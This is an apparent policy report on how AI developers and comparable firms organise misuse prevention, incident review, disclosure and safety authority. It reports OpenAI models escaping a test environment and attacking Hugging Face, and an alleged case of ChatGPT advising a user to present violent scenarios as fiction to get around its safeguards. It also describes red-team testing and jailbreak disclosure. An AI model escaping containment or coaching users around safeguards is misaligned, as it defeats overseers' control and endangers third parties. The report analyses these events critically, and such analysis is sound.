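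OpenAI says it is cautious about referring users to the police because a police visit can be distressing, especially for young people and their families. A visit can also be dangerous if armed officers expect a killer and find somebody in a mental health crisis. Novelists and frightened students may write about shootings without planning one. Some people tell a chatbot about violent thoughts because they want help to stop having them, and they may say nothing if they expect to be reported. In a country where the police arrest government critics, a broad referral rule could do more harm than the violence it was meant to prevent.

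A user's age also affects whom a company might contact. Van Rootselaar was a minor when OpenAI banned her, so a parent might have been an option, although she later killed her mother. O'Leary offered in the letter to work with the Canadian government on "unique considerations for youth" but did not specify any.

A company has options between saying nothing and giving the police a name. It could have a threat assessment specialist read every serious but vague case within a day. It could ask the police for a welfare check and explain how uncertain it is. If an immediate ban would remove the only source of warning, it could briefly keep the account open under close watch. This last option is risky because the chatbot might keep helping someone plan an attack, so it would make sense only if the company refused further help and had people watching around the clock.

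Whichever rule a company adopts, it should find out what happened to the people it referred to the police. Unless the police report back, reviewers cannot learn which kinds of conversation preceded real danger. Without naming anyone, a company could publish the number of referrals and the share that led to any action.

The retired man's case needs another rule, because OpenAI's revised criteria concern violence and he faces fraud. The evidence is much stronger here, since the request identifies the victim and sets a time. The company should first contact his bank, which can block the card within minutes, and then the police. Warning him directly might fail, because a stranger who calls about fraud on his account will sound like the fraudster.

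### Lawyers and written reviews

After a serious failure, somebody should write down what went wrong. Engineers who deal with ordinary outages do this openly. De Vesine, who has that background, would tell customers about a problem within about 15 minutes, update them every hour or so, and later circulate a full review inside the company. The review is "blameless", meaning it looks for weaknesses in the system rather than a culprit.

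Security reviews are also blameless, but lawyers control them much more tightly. Legal privilege lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers out of a court case. To claim it, the company has its lawyers direct the investigation, copies them into messages and shares documents only with people who need to see them. Lawyers would prefer nothing in writing, because a frank list of missing protections is strong evidence of negligence. As a result, engineers may have to stop other work for an urgent repair without learning why it is urgent. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts or remove a legal duty to notify people.

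In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), a law review article, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied how legal privilege affects investigations of break-ins. They interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators (the specialists who reconstruct a break-in). They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements to the victim's defences. Lawyers also restrict direct conversations between the investigators and the company, and limit which employees see the findings. Some prefer investigators who have never worked with the client before, because a court may see a regular supplier's report as ordinary business instead of legal work.

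The lawyers have reason to worry, because in 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report by the security firm Mandiant on its data breach, largely on the grounds that the bank would probably have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. But the precautions mean that a company pays experts to study its failure, then stops them from telling its engineers how to avoid the next one. Other companies learn even less. The interviews cannot show how many later break-ins this has caused, which would be very hard to measure.

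An AI developer is likely to have the same problem, whichever department runs the review. OpenAI now faces more than thirty lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge. In the letter, O'Leary describes the decision fairly clearly and admits that OpenAI would act differently now, which the families' lawyers can quote. O'Leary doesn't explain how OpenAI's system missed the second account or what Van Rootselaar did with it. A full review would explain both, but OpenAI's lawyers have an obvious reason to keep such a review private if one exists.

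Much less is known about how trust and safety teams review their own mistakes, and nobody seems to have done a comparable interview study of them. TSPA expects investigators to write reports, and treats a fast response as a sign that the first report was thorough. But these reports mainly explain what an abuser did, and a team can write an excellent one without asking why the company didn't notice sooner. The threat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish have a similar focus.

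A company could keep two documents. The first would contain a timeline of facts, which legal privilege doesn't protect anyway, and a list of changes with a reason for each. Everyone who has to make the changes would read it. The second would contain the lawyers' assessment of the company's liability. The company would still face legal risk, because a plaintiff could use the timeline against it, but staff would have the information they need.

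### When the safeguard itself is at fault

An investigation may also reveal a weakness in the model that other people could exploit. Software companies handle weaknesses through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a weakness reports it privately to the maker, who confirms it and prepares a fix. They agree on a publication date, often about 90 days after the report, so that the maker has time to fix the weakness but cannot ignore it. The weakness gets a public identification number so that everyone can refer to it clearly, and customers install the update.

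Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a similar system for AI. Their group included specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy. They recommend three changes:

- Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules about how to test a model.
- Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, beyond traditional security, and promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.
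- A shared coordination service would pass each report to every company it affects.

The protection for researchers matters because testing a safeguard usually means breaking the usage policy. A researcher who persuades a chatbot to write a fraud script looks like a fraudster to a classifier, and may lose their account. The coordination service would help because the same trick often works on several companies' models, so a developer that fixes its own model without telling the others leaves theirs vulnerable.

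Jailbreaks are harder to fix than software flaws. Programmers can often remove a software flaw completely by changing a few lines of code, but a model trained to refuse one version of a jailbreak may still comply when the wording changes slightly. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes a Mother Jones article which alleged, without describing its sources, that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. If the allegation is true, OpenAI can train ChatGPT not to give such advice, but it cannot block all violent fiction without refusing to help people write crime novels.

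Deciding when to publish a jailbreak is harder than for a software flaw, because the jailbreak may never be safe to describe in full. Companies could share the exact wording with each other privately and publish only the general method and how often it still works. They would need to repeat the test on each new model, since an old weakness can return in a later version. Reports would also have to state how many attempts succeeded, because a jailbreak may work only once in 50 tries, while a software flaw usually works every time.

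Some misuse exposes no technical flaw. A company that sent every case to engineers as a bug report could improve its classifier but fail to call the police when a case called for it.

### What the law requires

New laws oblige AI developers to report some incidents to governments, but they cover much less misuse than their names suggest.

| Law | Deadline | What a developer must report |
|---|---|---|
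| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Harm from a catastrophic risk; deaths or injuries caused by stolen or altered weights or by loss of control of a model; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California |
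| The EU's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets initial deadlines of two to 15 days | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have been involved in a specified way, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A successful bioweapons attack could meet this definition, but the fraud against the retired man and the sexualised images made with Grok would not. The espionage group's break-ins caused no known harm on that scale, and the group's staff approved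 the main steps.

The Tumbler Ridge attack would also fall outside California's definition. It killed eight people and injured 27, and did not involve the kinds of weapons the law lists. The 24-hour deadline would not have applied either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

The EU's definition is wider. A single death can qualify if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly, and under the voluntary code, a developer has ten days to make its first report. It is less clear whether a death outside the EU counts, or how much a chatbot must have contributed. Someone would also have to establish the link between the system and the death, which may take longer than ten days when the evidence is in a banned user's conversations.

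All three laws mainly produce reports about harm that has already happened. These reports can help a government notice that several companies have the same problem, but they go to a state agency or the European Commission's AI Office, and neither is responsible for visiting a troubled teenager. None of the three laws required OpenAI to contact the RCMP in June 2025, when only the EU's act had become law.

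US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse images once they know about them. Lawmakers could write that duty fairly easily because the images are illegal. But most conversations about violence are legal, and the danger depends on what the person intends to do. A law that required companies to report every alarming conversation would probably lead them to report far too many people, since they would be penalized for failing to report an attacker but not for reporting someone harmless, such as a novelist.

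## Who can overrule the product side?

At most AI developers, probably only the chief executive and a few other senior people can overrule those who build and sell the models. A misuse team can usually ban a customer or block a type of request, but to delay a launch or withdraw a popular feature it has to persuade one of them. Whether it succeeds depends on outside pressure, the executive it reports to, and what that executive is rewarded for. AI companies rarely discuss such disputes in public, which is why much of the evidence comes from social media platforms and corporate security.

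### Outside pressure and budgets

Security teams and trust and safety teams both cost money every year, and most people notice them only when they fail, but security has steadier outside support. Business customers often want to see an independent audit of a supplier's security before they sign a contract, so a CISO who wants a larger budget can point to a sale the company would lose without it. Insurers ask about a company's defences before covering it against breaches. Since 2023, US-listed companies have also had to disclose a breach within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

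Trust and safety relies more on regulators, advertisers and journalists, whose interest comes and goes. An advertiser may leave a platform that shows its products beside racist posts, then return once press coverage dies down. An AI developer that earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts has even less to fear from an advertiser boycott. Its business customers want it to protect their data, but they also complain when a misuse safeguard blocks their work, and nobody in the contract negotiations represents the retired man in the bank case.

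European law has narrowed this difference for the largest platforms. The Digital Services Act requires them to pay for an independent audit every year and allows fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, so their trust and safety staff can now cite auditors as well.

Budgets fit the pattern only loosely. Security budgets kept growing, but outside demand did not keep that growth from slowing. In annual surveys of CISOs by IANS Research and Artico Search, the average increase was 17% in 2022, 6% in 2023, 8% in 2024 and 4% in 2025.

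Trust and safety teams lost staff in the same period. For *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), Rachel Moran and colleagues interviewed people in the profession about the layoffs of 2021 to 2023. The whole technology industry was shrinking at the time, and politicians and users were questioning whether content moderation was worth having, so it is hard to tell how many of these people lost their jobs because they worked in trust and safety.

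X is the most extreme example, but its figures are ambiguous. Australia's eSafety Commissioner reported in January 2024 that X had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% since Elon Musk bought the company, and the engineers who worked on trust and safety by 80%. Musk had by then cut the company's total staff by about 80%, so trust and safety was cut less than most departments. But the loss of the engineers probably mattered more than the 30% figure suggests, because the remaining staff could still review posts but had few people to build new safeguards.

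Companies also make the comparison difficult by publishing one figure for both kinds of work. Facebook said in 2021 that it would spend more than $5 billion that year on "safety and security", which doesn't show how the two would have fared if they had competed with each other.

### When safety competes with growth

Meta, which owns Facebook, gives three kinds of reasons for its decisions. It stresses engagement (how much people click, comment and keep looking) to advertisers. Elsewhere it emphasises democratic debate and accurate information, or users' mental and physical health. Different departments pursue these aims and measure success differently. The people responsible for engagement have figures that translate directly into advertising revenue, while those responsible for users' health have to rely on experiments and satisfaction surveys.

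Documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, suggest that Facebook usually chose engagement when the aims conflicted. The Wall Street Journal described one from April 2020, in which an employee reported Mark Zuckerberg's response to a proposal for slowing the spread of false and divisive posts. Facebook had already made the change for posts about politics and health, but Zuckerberg didn't want to extend it if that would noticeably reduce the company's main measure of engagement.

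Haugen chose the documents to support a complaint about the company, so they may leave out disputes that the safety staff won. Meta is also unusually large and depends on advertising far more than most AI developers do. But the imbalance between the measures probably carries over to AI developers. A developer knows by the evening how many people used a new feature, but it can only guess how many frauds it prevented by delaying the feature.

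Staff who work on AI ethics have described the same problem. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 engineers, managers and researchers in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees had little formal power over products and depended on the support of senior leaders. They struggled to explain harms that had not happened yet, and clashed with product teams over features and deadlines. Many relied on personal relationships because nobody had settled when a product team had to consult them.

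They did make their reviews a normal step in releasing a product, and they built tools that other teams could reuse. They were most successful when they could argue that a regulator would object or that the product would be better. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics" because it leaves out concerns that neither argument covers. Their interviewees worked on many kinds of ethical problems, not specifically on misuse, and were describing their own influence, which they may have overestimated or underestimated.

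A misuse team could object to child abuse images because they are illegal, and to spam because it makes the product worse. Both arguments may fail against a successful scam on a stranger, because the scam may break no rule that applies to the developer and the scammer may be satisfied with the product.

Security staff have the same problem, even though their profession is older. Earlier research that Ahlawat and colleagues review found that security, privacy and design staff often achieved small or one-off improvements but struggled to change how product teams made decisions. Some security staff built code-testing tools that they hoped engineers would like enough to use, which is a sensible tactic when they can't order engineers to use them.

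### Does it matter whom the CISO reports to?

Security professionals have argued for years about whether a chief information security officer (CISO) should report to the head of IT. The head of IT is responsible for delivering systems on time and within budget, so a CISO who wants to delay an insecure system has to ask their own manager to miss a target. A CISO who reports to the chief executive can take the disagreement to someone responsible for both delivery and security.

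PwC's *Global State of Information Security Survey 2014* seems to support this. Companies whose CISO reported to the head of IT had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. In 2013, Juhee Kwon and colleagues found that companies with an IT executive in top management were less likely to report a breach.

Neither result shows that moving the CISO would make a company safer. A chief executive who worries about break-ins may move the CISO closer to them in the reporting line and also approve a larger security budget, and the budget might account for all of the improvement. Industries also differ in the attackers they face and in where the CISO usually reports. The PwC survey relied on companies' own estimates of their losses, which are rough at best.

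Oversight can even be associated with more reported breaches. In a 2016 study, Julia Higgs and colleagues found that companies whose boards had a technology committee were more likely than others to have reported a breach, although the difference shrank as the committees became established. A breach may have led some boards to set up a committee, and a new committee may have noticed or disclosed breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The first year's figures alone could therefore wrongly suggest that committees cause breaches.

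A better study would compare companies that moved their CISO for an unrelated reason, such as the retirement of the head of IT, with similar companies that made no change, over several years. Nobody could yet do this for misuse at AI developers, because too few of them are large, they reorganise too often, and they do not publish a reliable count of the harm.

A reporting line gives a person access to a decision-maker but not the power to decide. The NIST guide leaves that power with general management, which is defensible. A team that is blamed for every misuse but never for a lost customer would probably block too much if it had an absolute veto, turning away penetration testers and vaccine researchers with legitimate work to do.

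### Separating enforcement from growth and lobbying

Evelyn Douek, a law professor, proposes a different way to protect people who enforce rules. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that critics pay too much attention to individual posts. A large platform makes millions of decisions a day, but staff make most of the important choices earlier, when they write rules, set a classifier's threshold or decide how many reviewers to hire. An appeal can correct one mistaken removal, but it will not reveal that a lobbyist persuaded the company to weaken the rule.

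Douek therefore looks to the law on government agencies, which often separates the officials who investigate a case from those who judge it. She proposes that regulators require platforms to similarly separate the people who enforce the content rules from those whose performance depends on other goals, such as growing the product or keeping politicians happy.

Facebook's content policy staff belonged to the same organisation as its lobbyists, so an executive who needed the goodwill of a governing party also had influence over how the company treated that party's posts. Even an honest executive could find it difficult to set aside one job while doing the other, and users would have reason to doubt the executive's decisions even when they were correct.

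The Digital Services Act contains a limited version of this idea. The largest platforms must have a compliance department that is independent of their operations and whose head reports directly to the company's top management body. The company cannot dismiss that person without the body's approval. This protects a compliance head who reports problems, but their job is to check that the platform follows the law, and a risky product can be legal.

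Separation suits some parts of misuse prevention better than others. Sales staff should stay out of decisions about whether to ban a large customer for selling spyware. But deciding how an image generator should respond to a photograph of a real person is part of designing the product, and a separate misuse team might hear about it too late. The Grok images show this difficulty, because the remedy was to change the feature. A company would need to keep sales and lobbying staff out of enforcement decisions while still letting enforcement staff into product meetings.

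Any wall also stops below the chief executive, who is responsible for growth, political relations and safety. Douek's proposal can prevent junior executives from quietly bending a rule, but the chief executive could still put growth or political relations ahead of safety.

### Facebook breaks up its security team

Facebook did nearly the opposite of what Douek later proposed. Until late 2017, Stamos led a central security team that included the people investigating the Russian campaign. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that the company had moved most of his staff to its product and infrastructure divisions, and that his group had shrunk from 120 people to three. The newspaper also reported that Stamos had pushed to disclose more about the Russian activity and that other executives had resisted. Stamos said at the time that his role had changed but that he was still fully engaged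 in his work.

When he left in August, Facebook said it would not appoint another chief security officer. It said it had embedded its security engineers, analysts and investigators in its product and engineering teams to deal better with new threats.

The explanation is plausible, and Facebook continued to remove deceptive networks in the following years. But the investigators now answered to people who also had to launch products, and there was no longer a chief security officer who could collect the worst findings from every team and take them to Zuckerberg.

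If the newspaper's account is right, the central team's leader lost the argument about disclosure while he still had all his staff, which suggests that the team had no veto even before the break-up. The break-up did remove someone who could object loudly, and having such a person is worth something. Facebook's later record cannot show whether the change helped or did harm, because nobody knows how many networks either arrangement missed.

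### Google moves its responsibility staff

Google's transfer of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs in September 2026 moved them away from the pressure to release models quickly but closer to the company's lobbying. The month before, Google had concentrated its AI leadership in California to speed up work on Gemini, after delays and the departure of some prominent staff, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). People who test a model for dangerous abilities could reasonably want a manager who isn't responsible for releasing it quickly. But Douek's other wall would also separate them from lobbying, which global affairs does for Google.

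The staff worried mainly about access. Some feared that they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and would no longer know which questions to ask, according to Blueprint for Free Speech. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES also reports concerns that the team would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

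Google denied that the change would weaken its safety work. It said that many of its teams worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing them closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products. The change may indeed bring some of these teams closer together. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, Google's trust and safety team was already part of global affairs at the time of an earlier reorganisation. If it still is, the people who test Gemini for biological and chemical risks now share a division with the people who monitor how customers misuse it.

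That earlier reorganisation, in early 2024, affected the Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against Google's AI principles. The team had reviewed more than 500 projects in the previous year, including Bard, Google's first public chatbot. Its founder, Jen Gennai, left, and Google transferred 90% of the team to trust and safety. The team had already been in global affairs, inside the office of compliance and integrity, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Employees worried then too, and Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

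A few months later, Google moved other responsible AI teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to the models. In two and a half years, the company has described moves in both directions, towards the model builders and away from them, as improvements. Each move could have been right at the time, but a team that keeps changing managers has to keep rebuilding the relationships that Ahlawat's interviewees relied on.

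An actual disagreement would be the best test of the new arrangement. DeepMind's Launch Review forum still approves new models. Google's public explanation does not make clear whether transferred staff who find that a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon could stop its release through that forum or only send the forum a report.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI moved in the other direction in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left that month. His work included training models to follow rules and testing them for dangerous abilities. Saachi Jain filled in while the company looked for a permanent successor, according to Stan.

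The merger was meant to give safety staff an earlier say in decisions about models. The drawback is that their disagreements with researchers now reach Glaese before anyone outside the research organisation has to hear about them. She might always side with the safety staff, but if she didn't, they would have to appeal to Chen, the chief research officer.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, including by helping people make weapons, and designed ways to prevent them. According to the newspaper, OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams and described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. Nobody seems to have lost a job. The timing attracted attention because, weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test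 environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI denied disbanding the team and pointed to its research leaders for each subject. They all reported to Jain, whom OpenAI now called its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In an update to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, The Next Web noted that nobody disputed that the work was divided by subject. It also admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating the story.

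The two accounts are closer than they sound, because in both of them different people are responsible for different dangers. They differ on whether those people still form a team. Authority over a launch depends less on whether they are called a team than on whether one person below Jain can assemble the evidence on all the dangers and recommend a delay. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the head of Preparedness a right to propose changes to the framework. If nobody holds that post any more, the safety side has one fewer person with a formal say. OpenAI could end much of the dispute by naming the current head, if there is one.

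On October 3, David Robinson announced in an essay for The Atlantic that he had resigned from OpenAI. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and had been there for three and a half years. He had also led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

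Robinson blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little time to be careful. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, a method it calls "iterative deployment". Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). One of his examples was the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants.

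OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. It could also point out that it paused a large training run to improve its safeguards. A defender of iterative deployment could add that no test before launch would have revealed a fake research centre in Latin America or the tricks that thousands of scammers will invent. Companies often learn about common kinds of misuse by trial and error, and each error is usually small. Robinson's comparison is much stronger for biological weapons, where the first failure might kill thousands of people.

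Robinson had an unusually good view of how much time the company allowed for safety work, because he had to describe that work publicly at each launch. But he is one former employee, and the attack on Hugging Face was a failure to control models, not misuse. His essay is good evidence that an experienced insider felt the launch schedule took priority over safety work. Showing how often that happened would require a record of specific launches, including who asked for a delay and who refused.

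The Tumbler Ridge lawsuit might eventually produce a similar record about a different decision. If a court confirms British Columbia's allegation that OpenAI's leaders overruled the safety staff, the finding will show that the people responsible for judging a threat could not act on their own judgement, even when no product launch was at stake.

### Anthropic's pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

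Anthropic's pause on new models is the clearest public example of an AI developer holding back products specifically because of misuse. It has a commercial cost, since rivals can release new models in the meantime. That cost is limited because Anthropic can still sell Fable 5.2, which it introduced earlier in the same month.

It is much less clear who made the decision. The Safeguards organisation builds and runs the filters, so its staff probably supplied the evidence that the filters were not good enough. They might have refused to approve the next release, leaving Amodei to explain their decision. Or Amodei might have decided on the pause as part of a wider argument that the industry should slow down, and asked Safeguards what it needed. The public facts fit the second explanation somewhat better, since he announced the pause in a personal essay together with measures on training and research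 that Safeguards doesn't control. One of these was a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which he called an experiment.

A chief executive's decision can protect people as well as a team's veto, and perhaps better, because nobody else inside the company can easily reverse it. But it lasts only while that chief executive holds the same view and can afford to act on it. A successor, or Amodei himself after a bad quarter, could lift the pause by publishing another essay.

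How the pause ends will show more about Safeguards' authority than how it began. Before the next model is ready, Anthropic could write down how well the filters must perform, who will measure them and who must agree that they have passed. If Safeguards then reports that the filters still fall short, and Anthropic holds the model back even while a competitor is taking its customers, the team will have shown that it can overrule the product side.

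## Can separate teams work together?

Separate teams can work together, but it usually takes a lot of effort. US regulators began urging banks to share information between cybersecurity and financial crime staff about ten years ago, but some banks still open three files on the same crime. Nobody seems to have compared AI developers that split misuse work across teams with those that don't. The best evidence comes from Twitter (now X), from banks, and from a small study of people who test AI models.

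### Twitter's head of security

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by "Mudge", became Twitter's head of security in November 2020. The chief executive, Parag Agrawal, fired him in January 2022. That July, Zatko sent US regulators a complaint that ran to more than 200 pages, according to Fortune (2022), and a redacted version became public in August.

Zatko's job combined security with content moderation operations, the daily work of applying Twitter's rules to users. An AI developer would create a similar job by putting misuse prevention under its CISO. But Zatko did not control all moderation. In his written answers to a US Senate committee (Zatko 2022, *Questions for the Record*), he said the Site Integrity team was in the legal department and had "overlapping responsibility for content moderation". The staff who received court orders and other legal demands were also in that department.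 Twitter had discussed moving part of their work to Zatko but had not done so when he left.

Zatko's disclosure included the Alethea Group's assessment of Twitter's work against misinformation. The consultancy interviewed staff and read internal documents, and Just Security's *Whistleblower Documents Show Problems in Twitter’s Handling of ‘Election Integrity’* (2022) summarises its findings. During the 2020 US election, Twitter relied on 100 full-time staff from its site integrity and safety teams, along with volunteers from the rest of the company. Employees described burnout, and Twitter postponed a new product because the election took up so many people. Twitter gave other countries much less help. Its site integrity team had no Japanese speakers, even though Twitter had made a Japanese election a priority.

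The finding about tools is the most relevant to cooperation. When the site integrity staff wanted even a small change to their software, they had to ask engineers elsewhere in the company who had no obligation to help, so the requests went on a waiting list. Analysts wrote their own code instead, and an Alethea representative found that labelling a single tweet took five different tools.

Alethea called the structure "siloed and not clearly defined" and attributed this to unplanned growth. Several teams used different criteria to decide which elections deserved attention. Staff in Brazil asked for more support in 2020 and didn't get it.

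Supporters of a single organisation would predict the waiting list. But a company could shorten it by reserving a few engineers' time for the misuse team, without merging any departments.

Twitter disputed Zatko's account, saying it had fired him for poor performance and leadership and that his allegations were "riddled with inaccuracies", according to Columbia Journalism Review. It also said it had tightened its security since 2020. When CNN asked about more than 50 specific points, Twitter replied that security and privacy were longtime priorities. Twitter responded more to Zatko's claims about security than to Alethea's findings about election staff.

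Zatko supplied fewer internal documents than Frances Haugen did about Facebook, so his disclosure depends largely on his own credibility, as Time pointed out. Alethea's assessment is better evidence because it draws on other people's accounts. But Zatko had recommended hiring Alethea, according to the journalist Taibbi (2024), who quotes an internal chat from January 2021.

One troubled company can't settle the question, even if every finding is correct. Twitter's teams lacked people, language skills and decent tools, and any of these shortages would have slowed them down in a single department too. The combined job lasted 14 months and left out Site Integrity, so supporters of putting misuse prevention in security could argue that Twitter never properly tried it. Opponents could reply that even a partial merger should have produced some visible benefit. Settling the argument would take records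 from several companies of how long similar cases took before and after a reorganisation.

### Findings that nobody wants

Sharing information does little good if the recipients don't want it. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) describe this problem among red teams, the staff who test models by attacking them. They interviewed 17 people in China, including testers at technology companies, outside contractors, university researchers and a product manager. Most were in their twenties, and more than half had done the work for less than a year.

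The testers' main complaint was that companies brought them in too late. Eleven described testing that began after the software was built, when fixing a serious problem was expensive and delayed the launch. One contractor's boss hinted on the fifth day that the testers should let the defenders (the "blue team") win.

Another contractor tested an AI system for weather forecasting. His team made it produce false disaster warnings, which managers at first thought might make entertaining publicity. The testers then gained enough access to pause the system's weather sensors. The managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop, and the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

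Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. They call a second obstacle "mediocracy", which means doing only enough to avoid punishment. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be second-worst in its industry at complying with safety rules, because regulators would go after the worst. At a social media company, four testers each received part of a list of forbidden words and discussed little else.

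The third obstacle, inertia, came from working too closely with the developers. Testers who knew how colleagues had trained a model tended to attack it in the ways those colleagues expected. One manager told testers to skip any published attack method, assuming the engineers had already defended against it. A misuse team that shares a manager with the engineers who build classifiers could likewise look mainly for misuse that the classifiers already catch.

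The size and seniority of each team mattered too. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, so the engineers' view of a flaw would likely prevail.

The sample is small and comes from one country, and testing a model before release is different from investigating its users. Ren and colleagues also did not count how many findings led to repairs. Still, a shared database would not have helped the weather testers, because their managers already understood the finding and disliked it.

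### A shared vocabulary for attacks

Teams that want to cooperate may still use the same word for different things. To a hacking specialist, "exploitation" means running unauthorised code on a victim's computer, but to a specialist in influence campaigns it can mean using fake accounts and gullible people to spread a message. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposes a common vocabulary called the Online Operations Kill Chain, which divides hacking, fraud, harassment and influence campaigns into the same ten phases. The name refers to the idea that defenders can disrupt an operation by breaking any link in the chain.

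Nimmo and Hutchins apply it to the Russian military intelligence operation that stole and leaked e-mails from Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign.

| Phase | What the Russian operators did |
|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring assets | Leased servers, wrote malware, opened e-mail and social media accounts |
| 2. Disguising assets | Invented people such as "Alice Donovan"; registered web addresses that looked like Google's |
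| 3. Gathering information | Researched victims on social media and looked for details of their computer networks |
| 4. Coordinating and planning | Worked through the military chain of command and between two separate units |
| 5. Testing defences | Checked that the malware could connect to the target and send data out |
| 6. Evading detection | Hid malicious links behind link shorteners; moved stolen data through an intermediate server |
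| 7. Indiscriminate engagement | Posted on a blog for anyone who happened to find it |
| 8. Targeted engagement | E-mailed malicious links to chosen victims; offered articles and stolen material to news sites |
| 9. Compromising assets | Used stolen passwords to enter a server; recorded keystrokes and took screenshots |
| 10. Enabling longevity | Deleted logs; used an invented hacker to deny Russian involvement |

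A security team would know most about the malware and stolen passwords used in an operation, while a trust and safety team would know most about the invented people and their accounts. If both teams describe the operation as one chain of phases, each can see where the other's evidence fits. An operation doesn't have to include every phase. For example, Nimmo and Hutchins found no sign that the operators of a 2020 campaign built around a fake news site had broken into anything.

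Each phase divides into techniques, and each technique into specific procedures. For example, acquiring an e-mail address is a technique, and one procedure for it is getting an encrypted address from a particular provider. This detail helps investigators choose what to look for. Suppose an influence campaign uses an obscure e-mail provider and computer-generated profile pictures. If the company has recorded the same kind of picture in spam, harassment and spying cases, but has no record of the e-mail provider in any of them, engineers should first build a way to detect the pictures. They might then catch several kinds of abuse before the accounts post anything.

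The bank case fits the chain well. The customer acquired five accounts, disguised his purpose with a story about a course, gathered a retired man's details and prepared a targeted phone call. One of the accounts belonged to the accounting firm, which made it a compromised asset.

The chain does not fit a lone person in crisis. Nimmo and Hutchins define an online operation as a coordinated set of activities with the apparent intent of causing harm, which does not describe someone telling a chatbot that they want to die. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second ChatGPT account would count as "enabling longevity", but the chain would not have helped a reviewer judge how likely she was to attack anyone. It deliberately leaves out whatever investigators can only guess at, and judging a threat depends partly on guesses about a person's state of mind.

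The chain also doesn't suit a single dangerous question. A request for help with growing a virus could be classed as "gathering information" whoever sent it, and there may be no earlier or later step to show what they intended. The phases don't rank cases by harm either. An AI developer could use the chain for organised misuse, but it would need another method for people in distress and for scientific questions.

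Nimmo and Hutchins drew on the kinds of abuse that Meta's investigators regularly handle and demonstrate the chain on three known operations. This shows that the vocabulary can describe such cases, but not that teams using it catch them sooner.

### What happened when banks tried

Banks split similar work among several departments. A single theft can involve cybersecurity staff, who protect the bank's systems; fraud staff, who try to stop thefts from customers; and anti-money-laundering staff, who report suspicious transactions to the government.

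FinCEN (2016), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, advised banks to have their anti-money-laundering and cybersecurity units work together to identify suspicious activity. It also asked them to include technical details, such as timestamped IP addresses and device identifiers, in their reports to the government. Without those details, an analyst looking at an odd transfer can't tell that the same device has logged into 20 other accounts.

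The consultancy Protiviti writes that, despite regulators' encouragement, combining these functions long remained "mostly an aspirational concept" outside a handful of larger institutions. Lawrence Zelvin, who runs the financial crimes unit at the bank BMO, described the result of this separation at a conference covered in ProSight's *As Threats Converge, Banks Rethink Fraud-Cyber Cooperation*. After an attempt to take over a customer's account, the cybersecurity team resets the password, the fraud team examines the payments and a branch handles the complaint. The bank then has three cases that "never" come together. He said many banks still use 10 to 12 case systems for one event.

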